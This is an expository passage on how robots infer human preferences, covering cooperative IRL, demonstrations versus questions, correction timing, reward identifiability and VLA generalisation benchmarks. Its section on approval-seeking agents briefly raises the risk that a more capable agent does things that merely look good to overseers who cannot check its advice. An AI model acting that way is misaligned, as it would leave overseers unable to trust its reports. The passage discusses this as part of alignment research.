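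In the game, the person and the robot each have their own set of actions. The reward at each step is R(s, a_H, a_R; θ), where a_H is the person's action, a_R is the robot's, and θ is what the person wants. For example, θ might contain one weight for coffee on the desk and another for passing over the laptop. Only the person knows θ, and the robot starts with a probability for each possible value. At every step, both players act, see what the other did and receive the same reward. Because they share the reward, the person gains by keeping the robot well informed and the robot gains by learning, so the designer doesn't have to reward teaching or asking separately.

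Hadfield-Menell and colleagues use an example about office supplies to show how this changes the best demonstration. The person values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. They make two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose θ is 0.49, so the person slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to them, and one of each is worth 1. Someone who ignored the robot would make two staples, and the robot would then make 90 more, worth 45.9. If the person makes one of each instead, they lose 0.02 in the demonstration, but the robot then makes 50 of each, worth 50, which is 4.1 more than the 90 staples.

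The same reasoning holds for any θ between 41/92 and 51/92 (roughly 0.45 to 0.55). A person who ignored the robot would make one of each only if θ were exactly 0.5. So an efficient performance may not be the best way to teach a robot, even when the robot expects one.

They also ran simulations on a grid, with 500 random settings of θ and a robot that used maximum-entropy IRL. Robots did better after demonstrations designed to teach than after efficient ones. In one case, the efficient demonstrator went straight to the most rewarding area and stayed there, while the teaching demonstrator visited both rewarding areas, so the robot learned about both. Teaching worked best when the robot assumed a moderate β, the number that sets how reliable the person is. If β is close to zero, the robot learns nothing from the demonstration. If β is very high, many rewards predict the same route, so the person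 cannot signal which one is theirs.

Finding the best strategies takes a lot of computation, although Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues (2018), in *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, reduced it by an exponential factor and dropped the assumption that the person is perfectly rational. A more basic difficulty is that both players must agree on the best pair of strategies beforehand, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues admit that nobody can program the human half of the pair.

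### Showing and doing

People may not need programming if they already teach in roughly this way. Ho, Littman and colleagues (2016), in *Showing versus Doing*, tested whether they do. In their model, a teacher imagines an observer who takes the demonstration for ordinary behaviour and applies Bayes' rule to it. The teacher then favours trajectories that would lead this observer to the true reward R:

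P(teacher shows τ) ∝ P(observer infers R from τ)^α

The larger α is, the more strongly the teacher favours the clearest trajectory.

In the first experiment, 59 people recruited online moved through a grid with three possible goals. The experimenters told everyone which goal had the reward. People in the "Do" group earned a bonus for reaching it, and those in the "Show" group earned a bonus if a partner could work out the goal from their moves. For two of the goals, some routes ruled out the alternatives earlier than other routes did. The Show group took one of these earlier-revealing routes in 1.82 out of 3 trials on average, and the Do group in 1.05. This is striking because every route ended at the goal and so revealed it eventually.

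The second experiment was closer to the coffee problem, because its 58 participants had to convey what to avoid on the way. Orange, purple and cyan tiles could each be safe or carry a two-point penalty, and white tiles were always safe. The Do group took efficient routes, while the Show group went out of their way to cross different kinds of safe tile and sometimes stepped back and forth between them. The Show group revisited squares 1.38 times on average, compared with 0.10 for the Do group, but the two groups earned about the same number of points.

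Ho and colleagues then gave the routes to a standard IRL program, which did not account for teaching. It learned the true reward better from the Show group. But the experimenters had restricted the weights for the coloured tiles to zero or below. Without that restriction, the program might have inferred from the stepping back and forth that people liked the tiles.

Ho, Cushman and colleagues describe how a demonstrator can also use pauses, repetitions and exaggerations to show which actions are essential and which are incidental, provided both sides understand that the demonstrator is communicating. In the coffee example, the person might start towards the laptop, stop, pull the cup back and then go round. This takes longer than a plain detour but makes the reason much clearer.

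A robot that expects a lesson may misread a person who is only fetching coffee, because it also treats the absence of emphasis as evidence. Suppose the robot assumes that teachers who mind about the laptop pause beside it 80% of the time, and that those who don't mind pause 5% of the time. Earlier, one detour raised the probability of a laptop penalty from 50% to 89%. If the person takes the detour without pausing, the robot multiplies the odds by 0.20/0.95 and ends up at only 63%, even though the person minded just as much and had no reason to emphasise it. The robot may also make the opposite mistake and infer a lesson when the person drifts towards the window while on the phone.

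### Comparison questions after the demonstration

Asking a direct question avoids some of this guesswork, because the person then knows that the robot is trying to learn. In *Learning Reward Functions by Integrating Human Demonstrations and Preferences*, Palan, Landolfi and colleagues (2019) compared demonstrations alone with a demonstration followed by questions. Fifteen people taught a real robot arm to reach a spot while avoiding a block and staying low. With one system, they gave five demonstrations by keyboard, and the robot used Bayesian IRL. With the other, called DemPref, they gave one demonstration and then answered 15 questions about which of two trajectories they preferred. In earlier simulations, these amounts of data had brought the two systems about equally close to the true reward.

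After training on demonstrations alone, the robot often made no attempt to reach the spot. Stanford University's *Stanford Researchers Teach Robots What Humans Want* (2019) describes one case in which the arm "simply pointed straight up". Palan and his co-authors traced the problem to the weights IRL had learned for distance to the spot, height above the table and distance to the block. IRL had often given too much weight to the block. In one of the test scenes, the block was closer to the robot than it had been during training, and the penalty for going near it outweighed the reward for reaching the spot.

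Suppose the robot gains 1 point for every centimetre it gets closer to the spot and loses 1.5 for every centimetre it gets closer to the block. In the training scene, reaching the spot brings the arm 40 cm closer to the spot and 20 cm closer to the block, for a net gain of 10. If the block has moved so that the same reach brings the arm 30 cm closer to it, the robot loses 5, so it scores higher by not reaching. The demonstrations were consistent with these weights, but the reward did not distinguish the purpose of the task, reaching the spot, from something to avoid on the way, the block, so the robot could trade one for the other.

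A comparison question can target exactly this trade. The robot could show one trajectory that reaches the spot but passes near the block, and another that stays clear and never arrives. If the person picks the first, weights that put avoidance ahead of arrival become much less likely. DemPref predicts answers with the Boltzmann formula, treating the two trajectories, τ₁ and τ₂, as the only options. It then looks for a pair such that either answer would rule out as many of the remaining weights as possible. More precisely, it maximises the smaller of these two numbers, averaged over the robot's current beliefs about θ:

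1 − P(person picks τ₁) and 1 − P(person picks τ₂)

In the coffee example, a question about the short detour scores 0.02, because people with penalties of 5 and 50 would both almost certainly choose to go round. A question about the thirty-step route scores 0.5, because they would give opposite answers. The robot would learn more from one answer to that question than from watching dozens of short detours. It would take about 60 short detours to increase the odds of the larger penalty over the smaller one twentyfold.

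Asking questions also lets people express preferences that differ from their own behavior. Palan and colleagues cite earlier work in which people wanted autonomous cars to drive less aggressively than they themselves drove. Demonstrations from these people would show their own driving, but asking them to compare options can reveal how they want the car to drive.

Participants judged the DemPref robot better at the task and preferred to use that system again, and both differences were statistically significant. Stanford University reported that about 80% of participants, or roughly 12 of the 15, preferred the DemPref robot's behaviour. But they did not rate the system as easier to use. Each question took about 45 seconds to generate, for a total of 11 minutes of waiting, and some questions offered a choice between two movements that looked the same. DemPref's scoring method may partly explain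 these pairs, because two identical trajectories also score 0.5 even though the answer would be worthless.

The comparison also put IRL at a disadvantage. Palan and colleagues gave the demonstrators only one scene, and they expect that better features and more varied training scenes would have fixed many of IRL's failures. Still, demonstrations and questions seem to work well together. In simulated versions of driving, landing a spacecraft and reaching with an arm, the robot learned as much from one demonstration followed by ten questions as from 20 to 35 questions alone. But giving three demonstrations instead of one worsened the results on the reaching task, probably because the demonstrations were poor and the robot became too sure of the wrong weights. *Learning Preferences for Interactive Autonomy* (2022) includes a theorem that the most efficient order is demonstrations first, then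 comparisons.

Questions only let a robot choose between explanations it already has. A robot with no feature for the laptop will never ask about it. When Mehta and Losey removed a relevant feature, DemPref got worse with each answer.

### When the person steps in

People also correct robots without being asked. Most methods treat a correction as a new demonstration, or as a sign that the corrected trajectory is better than the original. *Enhancing Goal Inference via Correction Timing* (Wang, Wang and Fitzgerald, 2026) examines what can be learned from when the person steps in.

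The data came from 120 people, who each watched a robot arm put 64 blocks into coloured holes. The participants could grab the arm at any time, and they made 3,585 corrections in total. The robot was following planned routes, some of which led to the wrong place by design, but the participants thought it was learning from them.

A neural network learned to predict when people would intervene, given the robot's trajectory and the correct goal. It used seven features, including whether the arm was moving directly towards the goal and how clearly its motion showed where it was heading. Bayes' rule then converted these predictions into a probability for each goal, as in Baker and colleagues' mazes, but with the time of the correction as the evidence.

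Suppose the arm moves towards the red hole, then curves away to the blue one near the end. Someone who wanted the block in the green hole would probably grab the arm early, while someone who wanted it in the red hole would have no reason to step in until the arm curved away. So grabbing the arm late is evidence that the person wants red, even before they push it in any direction.

Wang and colleagues combined the timing of a correction with where the person took hold of the robot's arm and which way they first pushed it. For corrections in the first 90% of the robot's movement, this gave a better estimate of the goal than either source alone. When they included later corrections, adding timing made the estimate worse than using location alone. Timing also added nothing once the person had let go, because people usually released the arm right next to the goal. Timing therefore seems useful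 mainly for responding quickly, and only 6.5% of corrections in this study came before the robot had completed 70% of its route.

The network also predicted interventions better with all seven features than with a single measure of the trajectory's efficiency. Wang and colleagues conclude that the decision to step in depends on the robot's history as well as its current position. However, their robot only had to infer the correct hole, so the experiment doesn't show whether the timing of an intervention can reveal a preference about the route. In principle it could, because if the person lets the robot carry the cup towards the desk and grabs its arm only as it nears the laptop, they probably don't object to the destination.

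### Watching the person do their own share

When people and robots work together, the robot can also learn from the person's own actions. *Learning Human Preferences over a Human-Robot Collaboration* (Candon, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) studies this with a pizza-making task in which the robot passes the ingredients and the person assembles them. Both know which ingredients go on the pizza, but the robot doesn't know how the person likes to work. For example, they may want to add the cheese before the sauce, or have no more than two ingredients on the worktop at once.

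Their method, PIE, therefore keeps the outcome separate from the way of getting there:

R = R_goal + k R_pref

R_goal is the known reward for making the right pizza, R_pref is a weighted sum of eight features for order and workspace, and k sets how much the preferences count. The same unknown weights apply to both the person's and the robot's actions. If the person adds cheese while the sauce is also within reach, the robot treats this as evidence that it should pass cheese first in the future. The person can also press one button to approve the robot's last action or another to reject it.

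In 100 simulated collaborations, each making ten pizzas, the average error in the learned weights was 0.24 when the robot learned from the person's actions alone, 0.25 when it learned from the buttons alone, and 0.15 when it used both. Error generally rose when the robot assumed the wrong β for the person's actions.

The results with 21 real people, who made three pizzas each, were much weaker. The errors were 0.85 with actions and buttons together, 0.91 with actions alone and 1.01 with buttons alone, and the overall difference was not statistically significant (p = 0.07). Candon and colleagues also measured how often the learned weights would lead the robot to choose a wrong action. The rate was 33% with actions alone, 36% with both and 47% with buttons alone, so the buttons may have added little to what the robot could learn by watching. The people had also chosen their preferences from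 a list that the robot already had, which made the problem easier than it would be in someone's own kitchen.

PIE depends on the person wanting the robot to work the way they do. That is sensible for the order of ingredients, since both are making the same pizza, but someone who drops cheese from a height probably doesn't want the robot to copy that.

### Acting for approval

With all these methods, the robot still estimates what the person wants and then acts on that estimate. In *Learn policies or goals?*, an essay on the website Arbital, the AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano proposes training an agent to take the action its overseer would most approve of, instead of the action that best achieves a goal it has inferred.

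This sounds like a return to copying, so it invites the objection that goals are easier to learn than policies. Christiano responds by asking the reader to imagine trying to earn the approval of aliens. A reasonable strategy would be to watch them, use IRL to work out what they value and help them get it. An agent that seeks approval can do the same, so in the long run it should earn at least as much approval as an agent built to use IRL.

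Another objection is that feedback on individual decisions takes a lot of effort to collect, while ordinary human behaviour provides plenty of data about goals. Christiano replies that the agent can use that data too, and needs only enough direct feedback to confirm a few general hypotheses, such as "the overseer approves of actions that lead to desired outcomes".

The two agents behave differently when the inferred goal is wrong or incomplete. An agent that only maximises "coffee on the desk" carries the cup over the laptop. An approval-seeking agent treats that goal as an approximation it can set aside, so it can go round the laptop if it predicts that the person would object to carrying the cup over it.

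But the robot needs evidence to make that prediction. If it has seen only the silent detour, it has the same evidence as every other robot and may wrongly predict that the person wouldn't mind. Approval adds a reason to look for evidence about the route even after the destination is clear. Christiano's argument is also purely conceptual, with no experiments.

A more serious objection is that people can't judge actions they don't understand. A person can see that a cup is about to pass over a laptop, but may not see what is wrong with a complicated plan from a much more capable system. An agent that seeks their approval would then be limited by their judgement, or would do things that look good to them but aren't.

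Christiano accepts that this is a problem and proposes *bootstrapping* as the answer. The overseer judges the action with help from another approval-seeking agent, which might point out consequences the overseer had missed. He thinks there is reason for optimism as long as the overseer and the agent are together capable enough to evaluate the action. This also requires the agent's advice to be sound, and the overseer may not be able to check all of it.

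Another way to get past the limits of human judgement is to use IRL to split human behaviour into a rational part and mistakes, then pursue the rational part with better planning. Christiano finds this appealing but thinks it remains to be seen whether it can work. For the coffee trip, it would mean deciding whether the detour was rational or a mistake.

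## Can demonstrations alone separate ends from means?

A hall has two buttons. The left one opens the door to a kitchen with a coffee machine, and the right one opens the door to a broom cupboard. Every morning a person presses the left button, fetches a coffee and comes back. A robot that watches for a year could explain everything it has seen with either of two possible rewards, because pressing left is the best choice under both. The first gives the person +1 for leaving the kitchen with a coffee and −1 for leaving the cupboard without one. The second gives them +1 for pressing left and −1 for pressing right, whatever is behind the doors.

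Then an electrician swaps the wires. With the first reward, the robot presses the right-hand button and gets coffee. With the second, it keeps pressing the left one and walking into the cupboard, and its score goes up every time. However long the robot had watched demonstrations before the swap, it could not have learned which reward was correct. Fu, Luo and Levine (2017) use a simplified version of this example, with letters in place of rooms, in *Learning Robust Rewards with Adversarial Inverse Reinforcement Learning*.

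### Why the two rewards look the same

A single formula turns the coffee reward into the button reward. It comes from work on *shaping*, in which a designer adds extra rewards to speed up a robot's training, such as a small bonus for getting closer to the goal. Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which extra rewards leave the best policy unchanged. Take any function Φ that gives each state a number, called its *potential*, and let

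R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

In the example, let the hall have a potential of 0, the kitchen 1 and the cupboard −1, with γ at 1.

| Step | Coffee reward R | Φ(s′) − Φ(s) | Button reward R′ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Press left, enter the kitchen | 0 | +1 | +1 |
| Leave the kitchen | +1 | −1 | 0 |
| Press right, enter the cupboard | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| Leave the cupboard | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The potential pays for the coffee early, when the person presses the button, and takes the payment back when they leave the kitchen. Over a trajectory of T steps, the extra terms add up to

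Σ γ^t (γΦ(s_{t+1}) − Φ(s_t)) = γ^T Φ(s_T) − Φ(s₀)

because every potential between the first and the last appears once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign. Designers set Φ to zero in states that end the task, and in a task that never ends, a γ below 1 shrinks the first term towards nothing. That leaves −Φ(s₀), which is the same for every trajectory from the same starting point, so the best trajectory stays the best. Lecture slides from Brown University (2024) give a simple way to see why the form matters. Without discounting, the extra rewards have to cancel around any loop, or the robot could earn them by going round in circles.

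Ng and colleagues also proved that, apart from multiplying all the rewards by a positive number, this is the only kind of change guaranteed to preserve the best policy when nothing more is known about the environment. This is useful for designing a reward, but for inferring one it means that every choice of Φ gives another reward that fits the demonstrations equally well.

In the old building the choice is harmless, because all these rewards lead to the same behaviour. The harm comes when the robot stores the shaped reward as a score for actions and takes it somewhere else. If F(s, a) is the state that action a led to in the old building, the stored score is

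r̂(s, a) = R(s, a) + γΦ(F(s, a)) − Φ(s)

The reward now includes the old wiring through F. After the swap, the robot still gets the bonus for reaching the kitchen when it presses left, even though pressing left leads to the cupboard.

Storing a score for each whole step, including where it led, doesn't solve this problem. The robot learns "+1 for pressing left and arriving in the kitchen", but after the swap it needs a score for pressing left and arriving in the cupboard. That never happened in the old building, so any number fits the data. Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2022) prove a general version of this in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*. If rewards may depend on the next state, the learned reward for an action could be anything wherever that action has different effects in the new environment.

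### Learning a reward for states only

Fu and his co-authors proposed that the robot should learn a reward that depends only on the state, and so has nowhere to store a liking for buttons. Their method, adversarial IRL, adapts Ho and Ermon's generative adversarial imitation. The discriminator D now estimates the chance that a step came from the person, and it has a fixed form:

D(s, a, s′) = exp f(s, a, s′) / (exp f(s, a, s′) + π(a | s))

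where π is the robot's current policy. When the copying succeeds, D is ½ everywhere, as in the earlier method. But D can be ½ only if exp f equals π, so f ends up as the logarithm of the probability that the person takes each action, and the robot can keep it.

If f may be any function of states and actions, it is still a poor reward to keep. It scores each action by how good it was in the training environment, which amounts to "press left". So Fu and colleagues split it into two parts:

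f(s, a, s′) = g(s) + γh(s′) − h(s)

The second and third terms have the form of reward shaping, so h can absorb whatever depends on the old environment. After training, the robot discards h and uses g as its reward.

They prove that the learned reward g equals the true reward, apart from an added constant, if three conditions hold. The true reward must depend only on the state, each action must have a predictable result, and all the states must be *linked*. Two states are linked if some state can lead to either of them in one step, or if both are linked to a third state. The proof uses these links to rule out shaping. If neither reward depends on the action, any shaping difference between them must be the same whichever state comes next, so all the states that can follow a given state must have the same potential. Because all the states are linked, the potential is the same everywhere and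 has no effect on behaviour.

The building with the two buttons fails the third condition. The kitchen and the cupboard are linked, because the hall leads to both, but the hall isn't linked to either of them. Each round trip includes the hall and one of the rooms once each, so without discounting, the robot could add 5 to the hall's reward and subtract 5 from each room's without changing which button is best. In a new building where it can also stand still, it might then wait in the hall forever. If the person had been free to wait in the hall and had pressed the button anyway, the demonstrations would have ruled this out.

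In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021) show that links between states aren't enough on their own. If a person has only one action available, chance events may link all the states, yet watching the person reveals nothing about their preferences. They show that the linking condition is exactly right when actions have predictable results, or when there are enough actions with independent effects to match the number of possible next states. The method *f-IRL* (2020) relies on the same theorems about state-only rewards.

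The 2017 experiments tested the idea in simulation. In small random environments with 16 states and four actions, the state-only version recovered the true reward, and a policy trained on that reward was optimal after the transitions changed. A version that could also use actions did slightly better than random. In a maze where the way around a wall moved from the left to the right, only the state-only version reached the goal consistently. The others had learned rewards that favored the old path, which was now blocked.

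The hardest test used a simulated four-legged robot called an ant. After it had learned from demonstrations of running, the experimenters shrank and disabled its two front legs. With the state-only reward, it learned to turn and crawl forwards on its hind legs, scoring 130 on average over five runs. A policy copied with Ho and Ermon's method scored −59 and didn't move forwards, while training on the true reward scored 316. So the state-only reward preserved the aim of moving forwards, but the robot scored less than half as much as it did with the true reward.

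### The price of a state-only reward

The theorem assumes, rather than proves, that the person cares about states, and that assumption settles the question about the buttons. Suppose the person presses the left button because the right one gives people a small electric shock. A robot with a state-only reward has to conclude that the person likes the kitchen. After the wires change, it will press the button with the shock on their behalf.

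Fu and his co-authors prove that, within their framework, when the true reward depends only on the state, a learned reward must also depend only on the state to give the right behaviour under every possible set of dynamics. This restriction can lower performance even when the environment stays the same. In one such test, on a simulated running cheetah, the version that could use actions scored 1,840 and the state-only version scored 892.

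A state-only reward can still express more than an outcome preference. It can penalise every moment the cup spends above the laptop, since the cup's position is part of the state. Penalising a grip on the cup's rim is possible only if the state includes the grip.

Adding the last action to the state would let a state-only reward favour states where left was the last button pressed, but it would also bring back the original problem. In the old building, the robot sees only "in the kitchen, after pressing left" and "in the cupboard, after pressing right". No state there leads to "in the cupboard, after pressing left", so nothing links it to the others. The theorem then no longer applies, because its guarantee depends on keeping the means out of the state.

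### What unlimited data would still leave open

The button problem might seem to come from watching someone who always does the same thing. Cao and his co-authors consider a more informative demonstrator, the noisily rational one of maximum causal entropy IRL. They also suppose that the robot has watched for so long that it knows the probability of every action exactly. For any function v that assigns a value to each state, they show that one reward explains the behaviour:

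R(s, a) = λ log π(a | s) + v(s) − γ Σ P(s′ | s, a) v(s′)

Here λ plays the role of 1/β, so a larger λ means a more erratic person, and the sum runs over the possible next states. The robot can choose any v. If v is zero everywhere, only λ log π(a | s) remains, which is the reward of someone who never looks ahead and just enjoys the actions they tend to take. So a preference for the actions themselves, such as "they like pressing left", can always explain any behaviour in a single environment.

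Counting the unknowns gives the same result. With 100 states and four actions, there are 400 rewards to find. The action probabilities in each state must sum to one, so the policy gives only three independent numbers per state, or 300 in all. That leaves 100 unknowns, one for each state's value.

A person's choice depends on both what they get now and what they expect to get later. To separate the two, the robot needs to see one change without the other, for example by watching people with different amounts of patience. Suppose that being in the kitchen is worth 3 more than being in the cupboard, β is 1, and the reward comes one step after pressing the button. Someone with a discount factor of 0.9 presses left about 94% of the time, and someone with a discount factor of 0.3 about 71% of the time. If they just liked the left button, their patience would make no difference. *Identifiability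 and generalizability from multiple experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) examines this case, with two experts who differ only in their discount factors.

A deadline can help in a similar way. Near closing time, the person may have time to press a button but not to get any coffee. If they still press left just as reliably, they probably like pressing the button itself. Cao and his co-authors prove that, under certain conditions on how the states connect, behaviour leading up to a known deadline determines the reward apart from a constant. But the robot has to learn what people do at each point before the deadline, which takes many demonstrations.

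The learner can also watch the same person in two environments. If the effects of actions differ enough between them, Cao and colleagues show that the reward is again determined apart from a constant. Swapping the wires is enough to show whether the person wants the kitchen or just likes pressing the left button, because a person who wants coffee will change buttons. The swap still doesn't show how much of the reward comes from the hall, since every trip in both buildings includes the hall once and a room once. In practice, the two environments also have to differ by a reasonable amount, because if they are almost the same, small errors in the estimated probabilities can produce large errors in the reward.

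Skalse and colleagues find that a perfect demonstrator is less informative than one who makes mistakes. A robot watching someone who always takes the best action learns only which actions are best, not by how much. A Boltzmann-rational person makes serious mistakes less often than minor ones, so the robot can infer how much reward each mistake loses from how often the person makes it. With unlimited data, the only remaining ambiguity comes from shaping and from moving reward between the possible results of an action. This result depends on people making mistakes exactly as the Boltzmann formula predicts. Skalse and colleagues note that human demonstrators rarely do, and they leave the effect of a wrong formula to future work.

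### When the person's rationality is also unknown

*Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) examines how much a wrong formula could matter. It represents a person with a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns a reward into a policy and contains all the person's skill, habits and biases. The robot sees only the resulting policy, π = p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

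Without assumptions about the planner, any reward fits any behaviour. The proof takes one line, because the planner could be one that ignores the reward and always produces π. For the morning coffee, all of these explanations fit perfectly:

- The person wants nothing, and walks to the kitchen because that is what they do.
- The person likes each action they take for its own sake, and never thinks ahead.
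- The person dislikes each action they take, and always picks the one they like least.

Observing the person in a second building doesn't rule out the third explanation. If they change buttons after the electrician's visit, they could be pressing the right-hand button in the new building because they dislike it. Evidence from several environments rules out a love of the left button only if the person reliably pursues what they love.

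Scientists often reject such explanations in favor of simpler ones, but Armstrong and Mindermann argue that this fails here. They measure the simplicity of an explanation by the length of the shortest computer program that describes it. Given any planner and reward, a short extra instruction produces the policy, so no explanation can be much simpler than the policy. Given the policy, another short instruction produces each of the three explanations above, so they are about as simple as an explanation can be. A realistic account of someone's wishes and weaknesses needs a longer program. Reversing every wish in that account, and assuming the person reliably acts against their own wishes, gives another explanation that is almost as simple. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since a contrived one could make any chosen explanation short.

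Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that the robot needs *normative assumptions* about how people's wishes relate to their behaviour, which it can't learn from any amount of observation. They also observe that people regularly judge each other to be irrational and often agree about it, so people must already share many of these assumptions. The task isn't hopeless, because a designer could try to write some of them down.

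Researchers have also made progress with narrower assumptions. Armstrong and Mindermann cite work that infers someone's preferences together with a particular bias, such as overvaluing the near future, and work that learns the planner by assuming it is close to noisily rational. Another idea is to treat apparent mistakes as sensible ways of saving mental effort. Armstrong and Mindermann consider this extremely difficult in practice, and object that it assumes people's goals are roughly the same as evolution's.

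The theorem is less of a worry in practice for a robot that fetches coffee. Its designer can dismiss the idea that people are trying to spill their coffee and keep failing, and can assume that they mostly try to get what they want. That assumption will mostly be right, but it can be wrong about smaller, systematic departures, such as a detour that has become a habit, and the demonstrations won't reveal the error. Asking the person helps, but their answer is also behaviour, so the robot has to assume that they mean what they say.

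### Taking the laptop away

Under ordinary assumptions about rationality, changing the scene can be very informative. Suppose the robot is considering two explanations for the coffee detour: either the person has a penalty of 5 for carrying coffee over a laptop, or they get a bonus of 5 for taking this route, perhaps because it passes the window. Each step has a penalty of 1, and β is 1.

In the original room, the avoider's totals are −6 for the detour and −9 for the direct route. The route-lover's totals are −1 and −4. The detour is better by 3 for both people, so both take it about 95% of the time. Even after watching a hundred trips, the robot would be as unsure which person it was watching as it was at the start. The earlier Bayesian calculation for one scene could support a laptop penalty only because the alternative was someone with no reason to take the detour.

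Now suppose somebody takes the laptop away. The avoider's totals are −4 for the direct route and −6 for the other, so the avoider goes direct about 88% of the time. The route-lover's totals are still −4 and −1, so the route-lover goes direct about 5% of the time. A single direct trip therefore favours the first explanation by about 19 to 1, which raises the robot's confidence in it from 50% to 95%.

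The same method can help with the harder question of whether someone who avoids the laptop cares about the path or the outcome. They may dislike having anything carried over their laptop, or they may only be worried about spills. The test keeps the laptop in place but uses an empty cup. Someone who only worries about spills then has no reason to go round and takes the direct route 88% of the time, while someone who objects to the path itself takes it 5% of the time. A direct trip with an empty cup therefore favours the worry about spills by the same 19 to 1.

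Demonstrations can separate an end from a means if the robot's hypotheses include both explanations and it sees a scene where they predict different behaviour. A scene that separates one pair of explanations may not separate others. For example, if the person clears away a lamp along with the laptop, a direct trip afterwards doesn't show which of the two they had been avoiding.

### Choosing the scenes

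Larian, Lin and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning*, study how a teacher should choose several environments to teach in. They assume, like Abbeel and Ng, that the reward is a weighted sum of features. Each time the person prefers one trajectory to another, the robot learns one fact about the weights:

θ·(totals of the preferred trajectory − totals of the other) ≥ 0

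In the coffee example, let the features be steps taken, squares crossed above the laptop, and trips past the window. The detour totals (6, 0, 1) and the direct route totals (4, 1, 0), so the difference is (2, −1, 1). In this room, the laptop and window counts always change together, so the robot can learn only about the laptop penalty and the window bonus combined. Without the laptop, the direct route totals (4, 0, 0) and the difference is (2, 0, 1), which separates the window bonus from the laptop penalty.

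Larian and colleagues prove that this limit is general. If a second environment contains a difference that no combination of differences in the first can produce, some wrong reward fits all possible evidence from the first environment but fails in the second. The limit applies to corrections and comparisons made in the first environment as well as to demonstrations.

The teaching program first lists every fact about the weights that the available environments could reveal. It repeatedly picks the environment that adds the most new facts until the list is covered. It selects demonstrations or other feedback within those environments in the same way.

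They tested it on two sets of 50 simulated layouts, holding back ten from each set to test the learned reward. One set had 6-by-6 grids, and in the other the robot had to reach a goal without touching lava. With demonstrations, the program needed an average of 4.3 layouts for the grids and 5.5 for the lava. The learned reward led to perfect behaviour on the unseen grids and nearly perfect behaviour around the unseen lava. The same amount of feedback, spread at random over the layouts, covered only a small fraction of the facts and led to worse behaviour in both sets. With only a few pieces of feedback, demonstrations narrowed down the reward faster than comparisons, because each demonstration shows that a trajectory is better than many alternatives.

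These results are good, but they come from an ideal teacher that makes no mistakes and already knows the true reward, the features and how every training environment works. A person teaching a robot about laptops could do something similar by moving the laptop and repeating the trip. A robot that only watches doesn't know the reward, so it can't use this program to decide which scene it needs to see next. It has to rely on changes that happen anyway. In an office, the laptop usually leaves with its owner, and then nobody has a reason to bring coffee, so the robot has no trip to watch.

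## What transfers when the scene changes

After a robot has learned from demonstrations in an office, someone may move the desk to another wall, buy bigger mugs or ask for tea instead of coffee. Defenders of copying expect a policy to handle such changes if its training data is varied enough. Those who favor inferring goals or rewards expect their approach to work even in scenes that look nothing like the demonstrations, as long as the robot has inferred the right goal or reward. The theorems in the previous section concern when a reward can transfer in principle, and experiments can measure how often transfer succeeds in trained systems.

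Most recent tests of copying use LIBERO, a set of simulated tasks in which a robot arm moves groceries, bowls and mugs around a table. Many vision-language-action models (VLAs) complete more than 90% of the tasks after developers fine-tune them on LIBERO demonstrations. Zhou, Xu and colleagues (2025) argue in *LIBERO-PRO* that the test tasks are the same as the training tasks, except for shifts in the objects' positions that are too small to see. A robot that memorised where to reach could therefore score as well as one that looked for the object.

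### Moving the object

Zhou and colleagues moved the target objects away from their training positions and tested three vision-language-action models, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5. OpenVLA and π0 never succeeded once the displacement exceeded 0.2 units. π0.5 sometimes succeeded up to about 0.4 units, but beyond that it also failed every time. The arm tended to reach for the place where the object had been in training. When the researchers removed a bottle of salad dressing, the gripper still closed on the empty spot, and when they replaced the bottle with alphabet soup, the robot picked up the soup.

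On one of the benchmark's four groups of tasks, π0.5 still succeeded 38% of the time after the objects moved, while the other two models scored zero. But π0.5 has both a newer design and more varied training data, so we can't tell from this comparison which helped. The experimenters also used a separate fine-tuned version of OpenVLA for each group of tasks but a single version of π0.5 for all of them.

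*LIBERO-Plus* (Fei, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested ten models under seven kinds of change. The table gives success rates for three of the models under five of the changes. OpenVLA-OFT is a later version of OpenVLA.

| What changed | OpenVLA | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 77% | 97% | 94% |
| Background | 25% | 92% | 79% |
| Wording of the instruction | 27% | 82% | 61% |
| Objects added or moved | 32% | 77% | 70% |
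| Position of the main camera | 1% | 60% | 16% |
| Starting pose of the arm | 4% | 37% | 7% |

π0's 70% with altered objects looks much better than its zero in LIBERO-PRO, but it averages over two kinds of change: extra objects on the table and a moved target. When Fei and colleagues separated them, extra objects made little difference to five of the models, including π0, while moving the target made a large one. They take the first result as a sign that the models focus on the right object. That may be so, but a robot that always reached for the same spot would ignore clutter too.

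The last row is probably the problem of compounding errors again, since the arm starts somewhere that the demonstrations didn't.

Some of the failures have causes other than copying. OpenVLA-OFT also has a camera on the robot's wrist, and a version without it scored only 17% when the main camera moved. This comparison is fairer than most because both versions come from the same family of models, and it suggests that a better view of the object helps a lot.

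### Playing back another task's signals

A robot that reaches for an object's old position may be wrong about where the object is, or it may be repeating a stored movement without looking. In *Not All Features Are Created Equal*, Grant, Zhao and Wang (2026) investigated this by recording a policy's *activations*, the numbers that pass from one layer of its neural network to the next, while it performed task A. They then gave the policy a different scene and instruction, for task B, and at every moment overwrote some of its activations with the ones from task A. If those activations represented something like "pick up the bowl", the robot might look for the bowl in the new scene. If they represented positions on the table, it would follow its old path.

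In simulation, π0.5 followed the path from task A 99.6% of the time, over 1,968 episodes, and completed task B in only 2.6% of them. Random signals of the same size had no such effect. Two other models followed the path from task A much less often, NVIDIA's GR00T N1.5 57.0% of the time and a small model called SmolVLA 52.1%. These path-following percentages leave out moments when the robot's movement was about equally similar to both tasks. That hardly matters for π0.5, where only 0.3% of moments were ties, but another model, X-VLA, scored 99.8% with 60% of its moments left out.

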